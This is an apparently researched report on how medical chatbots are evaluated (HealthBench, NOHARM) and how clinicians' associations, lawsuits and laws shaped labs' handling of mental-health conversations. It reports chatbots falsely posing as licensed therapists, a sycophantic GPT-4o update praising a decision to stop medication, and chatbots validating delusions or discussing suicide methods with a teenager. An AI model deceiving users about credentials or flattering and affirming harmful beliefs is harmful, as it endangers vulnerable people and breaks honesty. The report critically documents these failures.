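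In spring 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, together with a free version of ChatGPT for American clinicians. GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had web access and unlimited time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, treats the length-adjusted score as the main one for comparison, presumably because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

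In June, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, now performs about as well as OpenAI's frontier models on the company's own tests. This matters because people who can't afford a subscription may not be able to afford a doctor either.

### How NOHARM rates harm

NOHARM is based on questions that doctors asked about real patients. At Stanford Health Care, a generalist can send a specialist a written question about a patient and receive written advice. The researchers sampled from 4,356 of these electronic consultations from 2023 and 2024 until they had 149 candidate cases. They rewrote details so that nobody could identify the patients, and specialists then reviewed each case and its recommended treatment.

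The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases. For each case, the specialists also chose ten small changes that should not affect the advice, such as adding an irrelevant past illness. The resulting 1,000 extra versions show whether a model's advice stays consistent.

Eight language models generated both sensible and dangerous actions a doctor might take in each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 options, such as ordering a blood count or prescribing a steroid. A panel of 29 board-certified doctors rated the options from 1 to 9. Three doctors scored each option without seeing one another's ratings.

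An option rated 7, 8 or 9 is something the doctor should do. A model that leaves it out makes an error of omission, which is mild at 7, moderate at 8 and severe at 9. An option rated 3, 2 or 1 is something the doctor should not do. A model that recommends it makes an error of commission, which is mild at 3, moderate at 2 and severe at 1. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the panel was uncertain, so neither recommending the option nor leaving it out counts as harmful. The researchers call an error severe only if all three doctors called it severe.

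One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a dangerous reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug given by drip. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in its answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving the drug again, slowly and with other medicines to reduce the reaction, which the researchers present as the weaker answer.

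Google models do the routine grading by matching each recommendation to the list of options. Their agreement with doctors was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 between the doctors. This is stronger support for automated grading than OpenAI had for HealthBench, probably because it is easier to judge whether an answer recommends a particular test than whether it seeks enough context.

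### Severe harm and the comparison with doctors

The 2026 version covers 20 general models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 among the general models. The clinical tools are OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and LiSA, from the medical publisher AMBOSS. AI companies have since released newer models, so the results describe what was available in mid-2026.

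In AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), following the worst system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. The lowest rate was 2.9%, for LiSA. A doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than inaction.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Lazarus's article gives the figure from an earlier version of the study, in which omissions accounted for 76.6% of harmful errors. A missing test is much harder for a doctor to notice than a wrong drug written in the plan, especially when the rest of the plan is correct.

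The researchers also gave cases to 101 American generalist doctors, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI modestly improved the doctors' plans, but these still scored lower than plans from many AI systems working alone.

The doctors who used GPT-5.4 often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. The doctors and the model were evidently missing different things. When doctors used AI on a case, they sent it fewer than two messages on average.

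As with HealthBench, the rubric favours answers that list a greater number of appropriate actions. A busy doctor may leave out routine follow-up advice because she expects to give it in person. The researchers gave people and models nearly the same instructions to reduce this problem, but the instructions don't remove habits that doctors have formed over years.

### How an average can hide an omission

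Under a HealthBench rubric, telling a patient with chest pain to go to hospital might be worth 10 points, and nine minor but sensible pieces of advice might be worth 5 points each. A chatbot that gave all nine but never mentioned going to hospital would earn 45 points out of 55, or 82%.

NOHARM gives a severe item 24 times the weight of a mild one. If the panel rated going to hospital 9 and each minor item 7, the answer would cover 9 of the 33 available units of weight:

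recall = 9 ÷ (24 + 9) ≈ 27%

Recall is the share of the appropriate advice that the answer included. Precision is the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, here 100%. NOHARM's main score, called F1, combines the two in a way that keeps the result low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.27 ÷ (1.00 + 0.27) ≈ 43%

NOHARM also counts the case towards the model's rate of severe harm, which good minor advice cannot offset. That rate is more useful than the F1 score to a hospital deciding whether a tool is safe, because the F1 score is still an average, and a model could raise it by improving its minor advice while making the same dangerous mistakes.

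HealthBench's doctors could narrow the gap by giving minor items fewer points. If each were worth 1 point, the same answer would score 9 out of 19, or 47%. But OpenAI's format allows at most 10 points per criterion, and the omission would still barely change an average over 5,000 conversations.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical test, calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" because points for meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. Its test has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. This rule penalizes answers that cover too little, but an answer could meet ten minor criteria and still omit the advice to go to the hospital.

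### Criticisms of HealthBench

Critics can object that OpenAI created the test, supplied the grader and reported its own models' scores. The conversations and criteria are also public, so any developer could train a model on them. OpenAI argues that publishing them lets outsiders check the work, and several groups have done so.

*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that people set HealthBench's weights by hand without explaining why one item deserves more points than another. It also objects that OpenAI did not formally link the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. A criterion could therefore rest on a large clinical trial or on one doctor's habits, and readers couldn't tell which from the score.

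*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects what happens to patients, partly answers this. It compared all 1,135 criteria in the successor test, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. Of these, 150 concerned matters such as formatting and were set aside. Guidelines directly supported 881 of the other 985 (89%), contradicted 28 and had nothing relevant on 67. For the other nine, the guidelines acknowledged a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus.

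The check relied on a language model with manual verification, and the paper claims only 86% to allow for errors. That figure is good support for the doctors' medical knowledge. The 28 contradictions are a small share, but a model trained to satisfy them would learn to give advice contrary to a guideline.

A test can be poor even if its criteria are medically correct. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) checked three clinical benchmarks against a list of common rubric flaws and found such flaws throughout. It argues that a doctor can confirm that a criterion is medically correct, but not that it measures what it should. For example, if two criteria reward the same warning, an answer that omits it loses points twice. Unlike people who design examinations, doctors have no particular training in avoiding this.

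### Criticisms of NOHARM

The sharpest public attack came from Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, which was itself in the ranking. Disputing Doximity's score, he told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. He also complained that the study had not been peer reviewed.

The researchers report that one system's maker asked for a repeat during manual testing, saying it had been updating its product, and they show both results. They also keep 70% of the cases private. To see what cheating would look like, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both did almost perfectly on those and much worse on the private ones. None of the systems in the ranking showed that pattern, which is good evidence against memorisation, though it doesn't address every complaint about fairness.

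Other weaknesses come from how NOHARM defines harm. Its strict grader often records an omission when an answer implies a follow-up visit without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which models and doctors may both leave out as beyond the task. The researchers accept this and suggest that the real mistake would be for a clinician to treat the model's plan as complete. They also acknowledge that their panel came mainly from academic medical centres, where doctors may order more tests than a rural clinic could.

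The weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm have no medical basis. The researchers chose them because the ranking of models changed little when they tried nearby values. The ranking also changed little when they penalised long answers. It is therefore fairly secure, but a score of 80% has no clear meaning for a patient.

Even the ranking of clinical tools against general models may depend on the choice of test. Clinical tools did better in NOHARM, but The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* described a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models such as Claude and Gemini outperformed them. That study compared only two clinical tools with three general models, while NOHARM compared four with twenty. A hospital would do better to test a product on the kinds of cases the hospital sees than to rely on either result.

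HealthBench's doctors judged the text of answers, and NOHARM's panel judged what might happen if someone acted on an answer, but neither test tracked what happened to patients. Outside researchers have separately tested how well ChatGPT's health product rates urgency, but they also evaluated answers rather than patient outcomes.

### Individual doctors and medical associations

OpenAI hired doctors for their judgement but kept control of the test, deciding which themes to cover, how to combine the scores, and what to do with a model that scored badly. It also consulted clinicians individually about conversations with people in crisis. A doctor who dislikes how a lab uses her criteria can complain or resign, but she does not represent an organization's members and cannot call a vote.

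For much of the work, it hardly matters whether a medical association is involved. An association's delegates should not decide whether a rash looks like shingles, for example. The 262 doctors also came from far more countries than the AMA represents, and they probably finished their rubrics sooner than an association would have. Associations also have their own interests, including their members' incomes.

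But many of the criteria concern values more than facts. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria that OpenAI's doctors had validated. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, meaning that they expressed a view of how an answer ought to be. The three models agreed only moderately, so the share is approximate. One value judgment is how readily a chatbot should send people to an emergency department, which means weighing the risk that some people die at home against the risk that hospitals fill up with people who didn't need to come.

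Medical bodies have a better claim to a say in those choices because they answer to the profession that must deal with the results. It would be sensible for individual specialists to write the clinical criteria and for associations and patients' groups to comment publicly on the thresholds and weights. WHO's proposal for human oversight colleges was a step toward this. OpenAI's doctors did more than WHO's critics might have expected of a voluntary effort, but they contributed to a company's project and had no formal authority over it.

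NOHARM is more independent of the labs, but some of its researchers have consulted for Google or Meta. Its funders include the US National Institutes of Health, a government research agency, and had no role in the study. The team suggests that tests like theirs could become a standard part of regulatory clearance, which would let a regulator require them.

One medical body, WHO, did shape NOHARM. The researchers took their definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm from WHO's classification of patient-safety incidents, which they credit. This is a clear case of a borrowed concept, one of the signs of influence set out earlier, but WHO influenced the academics directly and the labs only through the academics' test.

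It is unclear whether any medical association has formally endorsed either test. Early praise for HealthBench came from individuals. Ethan Goh of Stanford told Fierce Healthcare that the test helped "fill the gap somewhat" in an industry that was doing a poor job of evaluation. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, called its use of doctors' criteria a very good way to evaluate answers. Both later worked on NOHARM.

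Companies that sell clinical tools quickly advertised their NOHARM results. AMBOSS claims first place, although the differences in severe harm among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026) promotes his company's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Medscape, a medical news and education company, has publicised its results on NOHARM and HealthBench Professional.

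It is uncertain whether OpenAI or Anthropic reports NOHARM scores in its own documents. Both could afford to run the test. *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the instructions from ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, estimates that a full run costs $125 to $400 for a large model. But a lab has less reason to publicise a test on which smaller medical companies beat it, and no medical body can require it to do so.

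## Mental-health conversations: clinicians' demands and the labs' changes

HealthBench and NOHARM judge one answer at a time, but in conversations about mental health, harm can build up over weeks as the same chatbot agrees with a lonely or deluded person every night. Clinicians' associations have made detailed requests about these conversations and OpenAI has published dated changes, so readers can check which came first more easily than in most cases.

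Two American associations, both abbreviated APA, made many of the requests. The American Psychological Association represents psychologists, who study behaviour and often provide talking therapy. The American Psychiatric Association represents psychiatrists, who are medical doctors.

### Characters that posed as therapists

The psychologists' first target was Character.AI, an app on which people create fictional characters and chat with them. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that one of the characters he had talked to falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In December, parents in Texas also sued, saying that their autistic 17-year-old became violent towards them while he was confiding in a character that posed as a psychologist.

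That month the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Dupré's *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots* reports that the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, asked the agency to investigate whether companies were deceiving the public by letting chatbots pose as qualified psychologists. Wright (2025), who later testified to Congress for the association, dates the letter to July 2024, but the two lawsuits prompted it, so December must be right.

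Evans told an FTC panel in February 2025 that the characters encouraged dangerous beliefs instead of challenging them, and that a human therapist who gave the same answers could lose their licence.

Character.AI rewrote its disclaimer after the first lawsuit and before the psychologists' letter. It also added a warning to characters with names like "psychologist" or "doctor", telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. Dupré then tried a popular therapist character, which undermined the disclaimer at the foot of the screen by telling her it was a human being with a licence and a Harvard degree.

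In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and its allies sent a similar complaint about Character.AI and Meta to the FTC, every state's attorney general and every state's mental-health licensing board. The boards were an unusual choice because neither company holds a licence. The groups said some characters had supplied invented licence numbers.

Some psychologists worried more about losing a useful tool. S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur, had 830 people compare advice from therapists and ChatGPT for fictional couples, and they rated ChatGPT's more highly. He said he could see at most 40 people a week. But reading advice for a fictional couple is very different from being in a crisis, and Hatch wanted humans to supervise any therapy. Expert involvement hadn't guaranteed safety either. The National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa,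 in 2023 after it gave users weight-loss tips.

### A flattering update and a death in California

General chatbots also tended to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. Users posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

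OpenAI said it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The company did not credit any medical body with its decision to withdraw the update, and public mockery is enough to explain that decision.

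Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide two weeks before that update. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods with him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

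OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In a court filing that November, it said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms by using it without a parent's consent and by getting round its protections. OpenAI was using its rules for users as a legal defence, as lawyers had predicted it would use its clause on medical advice.

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day programme in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company promised parental controls within a month and said it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Some users objected when their chats began switching models. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, replied in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied one message at a time.

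On 16 September, Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate committee. Testifying for the psychologists' association at the same hearing, Prinstein (2025) said that more than half of young people were using chatbots at least a few times a month. Hours earlier, OpenAI had announced further protections for teenagers, including software to estimate users' ages.

States were passing laws in the same months. Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental-health care. In August 2025, Illinois went further and banned AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administration but not to counsel clients. The state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill. The law probably doesn't apply to a general chatbot that never claims to offer therapy,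 even if thousands of people use it for that.

California's law deals with a situation closer to the Raine case. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and since January 2026 companies offering companion chatbots have had to publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. People injured by a violation can sue.

The next day OpenAI named an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up mostly of academics who study psychology, psychiatry or technology's effects on young people. The council gives advice, but OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns and could now relax most of those restrictions.

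### How OpenAI measured crisis conversations

OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care clinicians, from a network of nearly 300 that OpenAI had recruited, had helped over the preceding months. Each wrote ideal answers, analysed the chatbot's answers, rated their safety, or advised on the general approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad chatbot behaviour, and outside experts reviewed them.

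The company sorted the conversations into three categories:

- **Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies.** Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of extreme energy and often reckless confidence. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of such an emergency.
- **Self-harm and suicide.** About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
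- **Emotional reliance.** About 0.15% showed signs of a heightened attachment to ChatGPT, for instance at the expense of friends, family or work.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so these percentages come to roughly 560,000 people in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people counted more than once. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count, because even an accurate detector will flag many people who are not in crisis.

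OpenAI measured improvement in three ways. It estimated how often the new model's answers in real ChatGPT conversations fell short of the company's guidelines, compared with the August version of GPT-5. It had clinicians compare the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o. It also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

| Category | Fall in substandard answers in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Answers that passed the automated test, before and after |
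|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated test showed the largest improvement. In the first category, failures fell from 73% to 8% of answers, a drop of 89%, compared with a drop of 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons used different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader passed too many bad answers. The clinicians' figures are probably the most reliable, because a clinician can notice a bad answer of a kind the guides don't cover. However, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

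OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. If it found them by looking for the old model's failures, almost any different model would have scored better on them, even one that was no safer overall. The figures for real use avoid that problem, but OpenAI published only the percentage fall, not the rate of substandard answers. A 65% fall could be from 10 in 100 to 3.5, or from 40 in 100 to 14.

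In one of OpenAI's examples of the change, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The new model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and takes him through a breathing and grounding exercise. It then suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line, and continues the conversation. Some therapists would question contradicting him so directly, since arguing with a delusion can make a person defend it, but doing so is far better than agreeing with him.

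OpenAI changed the Model Spec on the same day. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and told the model not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that might be connected with distress and to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. It also added a section on respecting users' real-world relationships and gave it the highest level of authority, so a company building a "virtual girlfriend" on the model may not instruct it to cut a user off from his friends. The Decoder contrasts these changes with OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like.

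### What the associations asked for

The American Psychiatric Association (2025) sent its requests to the FDA ten days before OpenAI's report. They concerned products that the agency regulates as medical devices, not ChatGPT. The association wanted developers to train and test these products with established psychiatric questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 for depression. It also asked for labels disclosing training data and limitations, a ban on reusing patients' data without consent, monitoring after sale, and evidence that the products work fairly for different groups of patients.

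Finally, it recommended that the FDA "shift liability to developers from clinicians and health systems". The psychiatrists' request was quite different from the position of the World Medical Association, which had said that same month that the physician must bear final responsibility for treatment. The FDA may not have the power to grant this request, because courts and legislatures mostly decide who pays for an injury.

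Psychiatrists are divided on AI. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 40% of more than 2,000 members called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional methods, while 38% thought it would make professionals more effective. They agreed much more on regulation, with 77% wanting the FDA to clear AI therapy apps before sale and 78% wanting age limits for chatbots.

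The psychologists made the most detailed requests to AI companies in the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). They published it that November, about two weeks after OpenAI's report, and covered general chatbots explicitly because people use them for support whatever their makers intended. They asked developers to:

- state clearly and persistently that the user is talking to an AI, which cannot replace a qualified professional
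- detect and interrupt harmful conversations, and give people in crisis immediate contact details for human help
- limit flattery, and stop chatbots from validating delusions
- discourage dependence by prompting users to take breaks, limiting the chatbot's memory and making it seem less human
- prevent any AI from posing as a licensed professional
- submit models intended for mental-health support to independent audits before release, and have people regularly check a sample of conversations afterwards
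- give independent researchers access to data on training and use.

They also wanted psychologists involved throughout development. They asked lawmakers to ban chatbots that pose as professionals, make privacy the default, and require independent testing of any system open to children. They accepted that a chatbot could supplement therapy, for example by letting someone with social anxiety rehearse an introduction. The request about memory may be the hardest to reconcile with the others, since a chatbot that doesn't retain last week's conversation could miss a risk that has grown since then.

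The AMA wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups on 22 April 2026, according to Reynolds. It asked Congress to make chatbots disclose that they are machines and whether any human oversees them, to ban them from posing as licensed clinicians, and to let the FTC punish violations. Henry adds in *AI chatbots and mental health* that every chatbot would have to recognise suicidal thoughts and immediately refer the user to a hotline or further care. The AMA also sought limits on data collection and advertising, including a ban on advertisements aimed at minors.

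The American Medical Association's (AMA's) most far-reaching request was to stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness. Henry presents this as a flat prohibition, but the AMA's *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots* limits it to chatbots without "appropriate regulatory review". The AMA wanted regulators to look at what a product does, not only at how its maker markets it. Its chief executive wrote that simple disclaimers should not be enough "to escape regulatory review" (quoted in the AMA's *AMA in the News*, 2026). Regulating products this way would remove much of the protection that general chatbots get from the test of intended use.

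Oddly, the AMA calls these products "augmented intelligence chatbots", although no physician is involved.

### Anthropic and Google

In December 2025, Anthropic said its Claude app uses separate software to look for signs of suicide risk and display a banner with local helplines, supplied by the company ThroughLine. It also said it was working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, whose members include clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience of suicide. This is an unusually direct link between a lab and a professional body, though Anthropic didn't say which of its rules the association had changed.

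Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. In a harder test, Anthropic had the model take over real conversations that older Claude models had begun, and the rate fell to 70%. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.1, in the two conversation tests were 56% and 36% respectively. Like OpenAI, Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself.

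Claude's constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. Claude must still direct people to emergency services when a life is in danger, even if the company using the model has instructed otherwise. The AMA wants the law to require a similar referral.

Under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. In March 2026 a father sued Google over his son's suicide. The next month Google redesigned the panel that Gemini shows to people who may be in crisis, so that they can reach a hotline with one tap and the option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. Google was also a defendant in Garcia's case because of its ties to Character.AI, and both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families.

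### Requests and changes compared

| Asked | Done | Date of change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chatbots posing as professionals (psychologists, December 2024; AMA, April 2026) | Character.AI strengthened its disclaimers; OpenAI barred customers from implying that AI has credentials | Late 2024; November 2026 | Garcia's lawsuit; California's law on AI and healthcare licences |
| Challenge dangerous beliefs instead of reinforcing them (psychologists, February and November 2025) | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, then added rules on delusions | April and October 2025 | Public mockery, then reports of delusions and deaths |
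| Detect crises and refer people to help (psychologists, November 2025; AMA, April 2026) | OpenAI rerouted sensitive chats and retrained its model | September and October 2025 | The Raine lawsuit, with content from clinicians |
| Prompt users to take breaks (psychologists, November 2025) | OpenAI added reminders in long sessions | August 2025 | Concern about overuse; earlier than the request |
| Protect children (psychologists, September and November 2025) | OpenAI introduced parental controls, then wrote rules for users under 18 | September and December 2025 | The lawsuit and Senate hearing; psychologists commented on the rules |
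| Limit memory (psychologists, November 2025) | No matching change; OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on all past chats | April 2025 | Users find memory useful |
| Keep advertising out of mental-health chats (AMA, April 2026) | OpenAI excluded mental health and minors from its first advertising test | January 2026 | OpenAI's own launch plans; earlier than the request |
| Move liability to developers (psychiatrists, October 2025) | No matching change; OpenAI's terms still cap what it pays | — | — |

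### Whether courts or clinicians changed the labs

The timing suggests that lawsuits and press coverage influenced OpenAI more than clinicians' demands did. OpenAI announced its programme a week after the Raines sued and its teenage protections on the morning of a Senate hearing. The psychologists' detailed requests came after OpenAI had retrained its model, and the AMA's came six months after that. The AMA may have taken the idea of break reminders from the industry, since ChatGPT already had them.

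The lawsuits also prompted the associations to act. Evans centered his FTC complaint on two of the suits, and the AMA cited the congressional hearings at which bereaved parents had spoken. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, demanding that they address flattering and delusional answers, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025).

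But OpenAI had been consulting clinicians before the Raines sued. On 4 August it said that more than 90 physicians had helped it write rubrics for judging complex conversations, and in its September announcement it described the work as already under way. OpenAI also consults doctors for HealthBench, so it might well have addressed mental-health conversations without a lawsuit, though probably more slowly.

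Clinicians also shaped what the changes contained. ChatGPT keeps talking to the frightened user, takes his feelings seriously and helps him calm down, which is close to how a crisis counsellor works. A lawyer trying to limit OpenAI's liability would probably have had it give a hotline number and end the conversation. The clinicians who wrote sample answers are the obvious source of ChatGPT's approach. But when they disagreed with one another, as they did in about a quarter of cases, OpenAI decided what to train the model to do.

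The best evidence that an association directly influenced a lab is the set of rules for users under 18 that OpenAI added to the Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI said it had shown an early draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, and it published a supportive statement from Evans. This shows that the psychologists commented on the draft, but not what they changed. California's new law and the lawsuits had already given OpenAI strong reasons to write such rules.

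Legal and public pressure best explains when OpenAI acted, and clinicians' influence explains much of how the model now talks. The labs were much less receptive to requests that would have given outsiders power over them. The psychologists wanted independent auditors and access for researchers, but OpenAI keeps its mental-health tests for internal use. An internal test can catch a bad model before release, but the company still decides what counts as bad and whether to release the model anyway.

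### Outside tests of the changes

Newer models may not have been safer before the October update. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and the original GPT-5. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. The group wrote its prompts to expose failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they are still useful for comparing the two models.

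In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews technology for families, and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as a troubled teenager might use them. They found that the chatbots had become better at responding to explicit talk of suicide, but rated all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental-health support because the chatbots often missed signs of conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders when these emerged gradually.

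Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported a more specific failure in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, with simulated patients who had thoughts of suicide. Its crisis message appeared more often when the patient mentioned no method than when the patient described one. A clinician would treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger, so the message appeared less often when the risk was higher. The study shows that a serious fault remained after the October update, but not whether ChatGPT had improved, because the researchers didn't test an earlier version.

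In May 2026, OpenAI turned to risks that develop gradually. ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", which carry forward signs of danger that no single message would reveal. OpenAI says users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. For now, the company uses them only for self-harm and harm to others, so they may not help someone whose delusions are slowly growing but who shows no sign of either.

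The lawsuits filed in 2026 are poor evidence on whether ChatGPT improved, because families often sue long after the conversations. New cases will keep appearing even if current models are much safer. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot worsened his mania, but his case concerns GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The Raines' case was heading for a jury by July, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026).

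Clinicians are seeing more patients who use chatbots. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society survey in which 88% of 197 practitioners were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight. The American Psychological Association has begun advising patients directly as well as lobbying. In a June 2026 guide, it advises them to verify what a chatbot says and to limit their use so it doesn't displace sleep, work or time with other people, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026).

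## The American Medical Association on licences and liability

The AMA's requests about mental-health chatbots are part of an AI policy that its delegates have expanded since 2018. The association wants a physician in charge wherever AI affects a patient's care, and it wants software companies to bear more of the cost when their products cause harm. These aims are hard to combine, because a company that leaves every final decision to a doctor can argue that the doctor should be responsible for the outcome.

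### From 2018 to the 2024 principles

Delegates passed the first policy in June 2018. The AMA had already told its board why it preferred the term "augmented intelligence", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. The AMA defined the term in a later brief on state laws as methods and systems that "enhance human capabilities and decision-making". Jesse Ehrenfeld, then a board member, said in the AMA's 2018 announcement that AI combined with an "irreplaceable human clinician" could do better than either alone.

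On liability, the 2018 policy committed the AMA only to exploring the question. A year later delegates adopted the principle it still relies on, that liability should encourage whoever can best foresee and prevent harm to do so. The text appears in Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a doctor's proposal that reprints existing AMA policies. The 2019 policy applied the principle in three ways:

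- An organisation that requires the use of an AI system, and so prevents others from reducing the risk, must take on all the applicable liability.
- Developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, carry insurance, and reflect this in their agreements with users.
- Anyone who imposes or enforces a gag clause, which stops customers from disclosing flaws or injuries, becomes liable for any resulting harm.

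The AMA returned to the subject because of ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board approved principles to guide its lobbying, and the AMA said it would keep pressing to limit doctors' liability and keep it in line with existing malpractice law. In June 2024 AMA delegates debated a report and two resolutions but put off a decision until November, The Hospitalist reported. One resolution would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, which the first policy had already used six years earlier.

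The November 2024 principles are much more detailed. Before a sale, developers should disclose where their training data came from, how complete it is, how they tested the product, and what its limits are. The AMA calls voluntary compliance insufficient, as WHO had that January. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* notes that tools like ChatGPT fall "well outside the definition of a regulated medical device", so the association's demands on them need new laws or the companies' cooperation.

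In its 2024 principles, the AMA says that clinical decisions that AI influences should generally involve a "qualified human", which it defines as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This definition excludes nurse practitioners and pharmacists. The AMA also says that doctors should not be liable for a product's performance if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety.

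### Oversight, evidence and audits in June 2026

In June 2025, AMA delegates asked for clinical AI to be explainable and validated, as Robeznieks reported. A year later, they directed the AMA to lobby for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including those that diagnose or prescribe, to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. The laws would also require the tools' makers to have data on safety and effectiveness that outsiders can audit.

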